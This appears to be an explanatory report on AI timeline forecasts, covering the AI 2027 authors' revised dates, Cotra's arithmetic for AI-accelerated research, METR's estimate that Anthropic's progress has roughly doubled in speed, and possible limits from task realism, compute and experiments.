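| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The January dates were later than the group's earlier calculation gave, and some press reports gave 2034 as its new date. That date was for superintelligence, a later milestone, and matches neither author's median for the automated coder. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the authors published a correction that month, saying they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

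In April they moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo's August median is six months earlier than the simple uplift formula gives, probably because AI speeds up its own development in the full model.

The range around each median is very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

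The authors' closest equivalent to AGI is "top-expert-dominating AI," which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, their individual estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel for a similar milestone was about three decades later.

Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments and companies slow it down, as the authors want, AGI could arrive later than forecast even if the authors judged the technology correctly.

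### Reality compared with *AI 2027*

The scenario also made many numerical predictions about benchmarks, spending, revenue and other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that these measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

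The group calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo thought it would arrive in early 2028 at 60% of that pace.

Some of the results behind this average differ greatly. Coding uplift was far behind the other measures, partly because the authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but the authors judged that this had not happened. They graded their own predictions, although they had published those predictions in advance and also released the data behind their grades.

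### When AI speeds up AI research

An ordinary trend continues at a fixed rate, but AI could speed up progress by helping to build better AI, a loop that Amodei described at Davos. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster researchers would need to be for AI to double the overall rate of progress.

Her calculation begins by splitting progress into computing power and software. If each normally accounts for half and computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total:

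0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and their experiments matter equally, and only the work speeds up, software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. They would have to work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast.

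They would also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping progress at the higher rate takes even more help. Cotra arrived at a speed-up of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12, when using the company's internal models, but this is another informal estimate of the kind Redwood Research distrusted.

Cotra compares a tenfold increase in speed to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because people in larger teams get in one another's way.

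Because new discoveries keep getting harder, progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next one. Otherwise, the effect fades. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of the current speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied the speed-up from inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

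METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is uncertain. The estimated speed-up on the company's internal capabilities index is 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

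The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than its size. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private report was less definite, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).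 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models," so the statement does not confirm METR's measurement. One reason to take Anthropic's expectation seriously is that a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, but those investors also hope to hear that progress is fast.

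### The forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the model failed its first important test because it forecast progress that was too slow.

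The authors now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is a stronger milestone than the automated coder, the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
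| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of the company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The earliest date also comes from the model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. The authors wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

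Others had made the same error. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz took the surprise as a sign that outside forecasters had paid too little attention to what people inside the companies were saying.

### Do the measured tasks resemble real work?

Critics object that time horizons are measured on unusually tidy tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original set took people 30 seconds or less, and only seven came from its collection of AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR has since added harder tasks.

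A model's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, models' 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

A constant gap between METR's horizons and those on real work would not change the forecast much. If horizons on real work were a third as long as METR's, they would need 1.6 more doublings, or about six months at the current rate. The 27-fold gap between METR's implied 80% horizon and OpenAI's internal figure would add about 17 months. A widening gap would matter more, because horizons on real work would then be growing more slowly. Redwood Research saw no sign of rapid widening, but Naam, comparing OpenAI's figures with the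 extrapolated trend, found slower growth on internal tasks.

### Could chips, power or experiments slow the trend?

Forecasters who extend a trend also assume that whatever produced it will continue. Training compute grew quickly because companies kept buying more chips and building data centres to power them. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. If computing power accounts for half of progress, a complete stop in its growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. That would move the simple extrapolation from 2028 to 2030, even if software kept improving at the same rate.

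Software would probably slow down too, because researchers use many of the same chips for experiments. The reply in discussions of *AI 2027* is that better researchers get more from each chip. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress would still be five times as fast even if computing power stopped growing. But this assumes that AI could find those algorithms without many more experiments, which is the point in dispute.

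METR's estimate is some evidence that experiments have not tightly limited progress so far. If they had, no amount of faster thinking or coding could have doubled Anthropic's rate of progress.

Other limits are harder to put into a formula. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data could delay the automated coder. His co-author Brendan Halstead thinks the obstacle may be whether companies can trust AI's judgement and honesty enough to leave the work to it. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems.

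METR saw nothing obvious that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding, which matters most for extending the trend.
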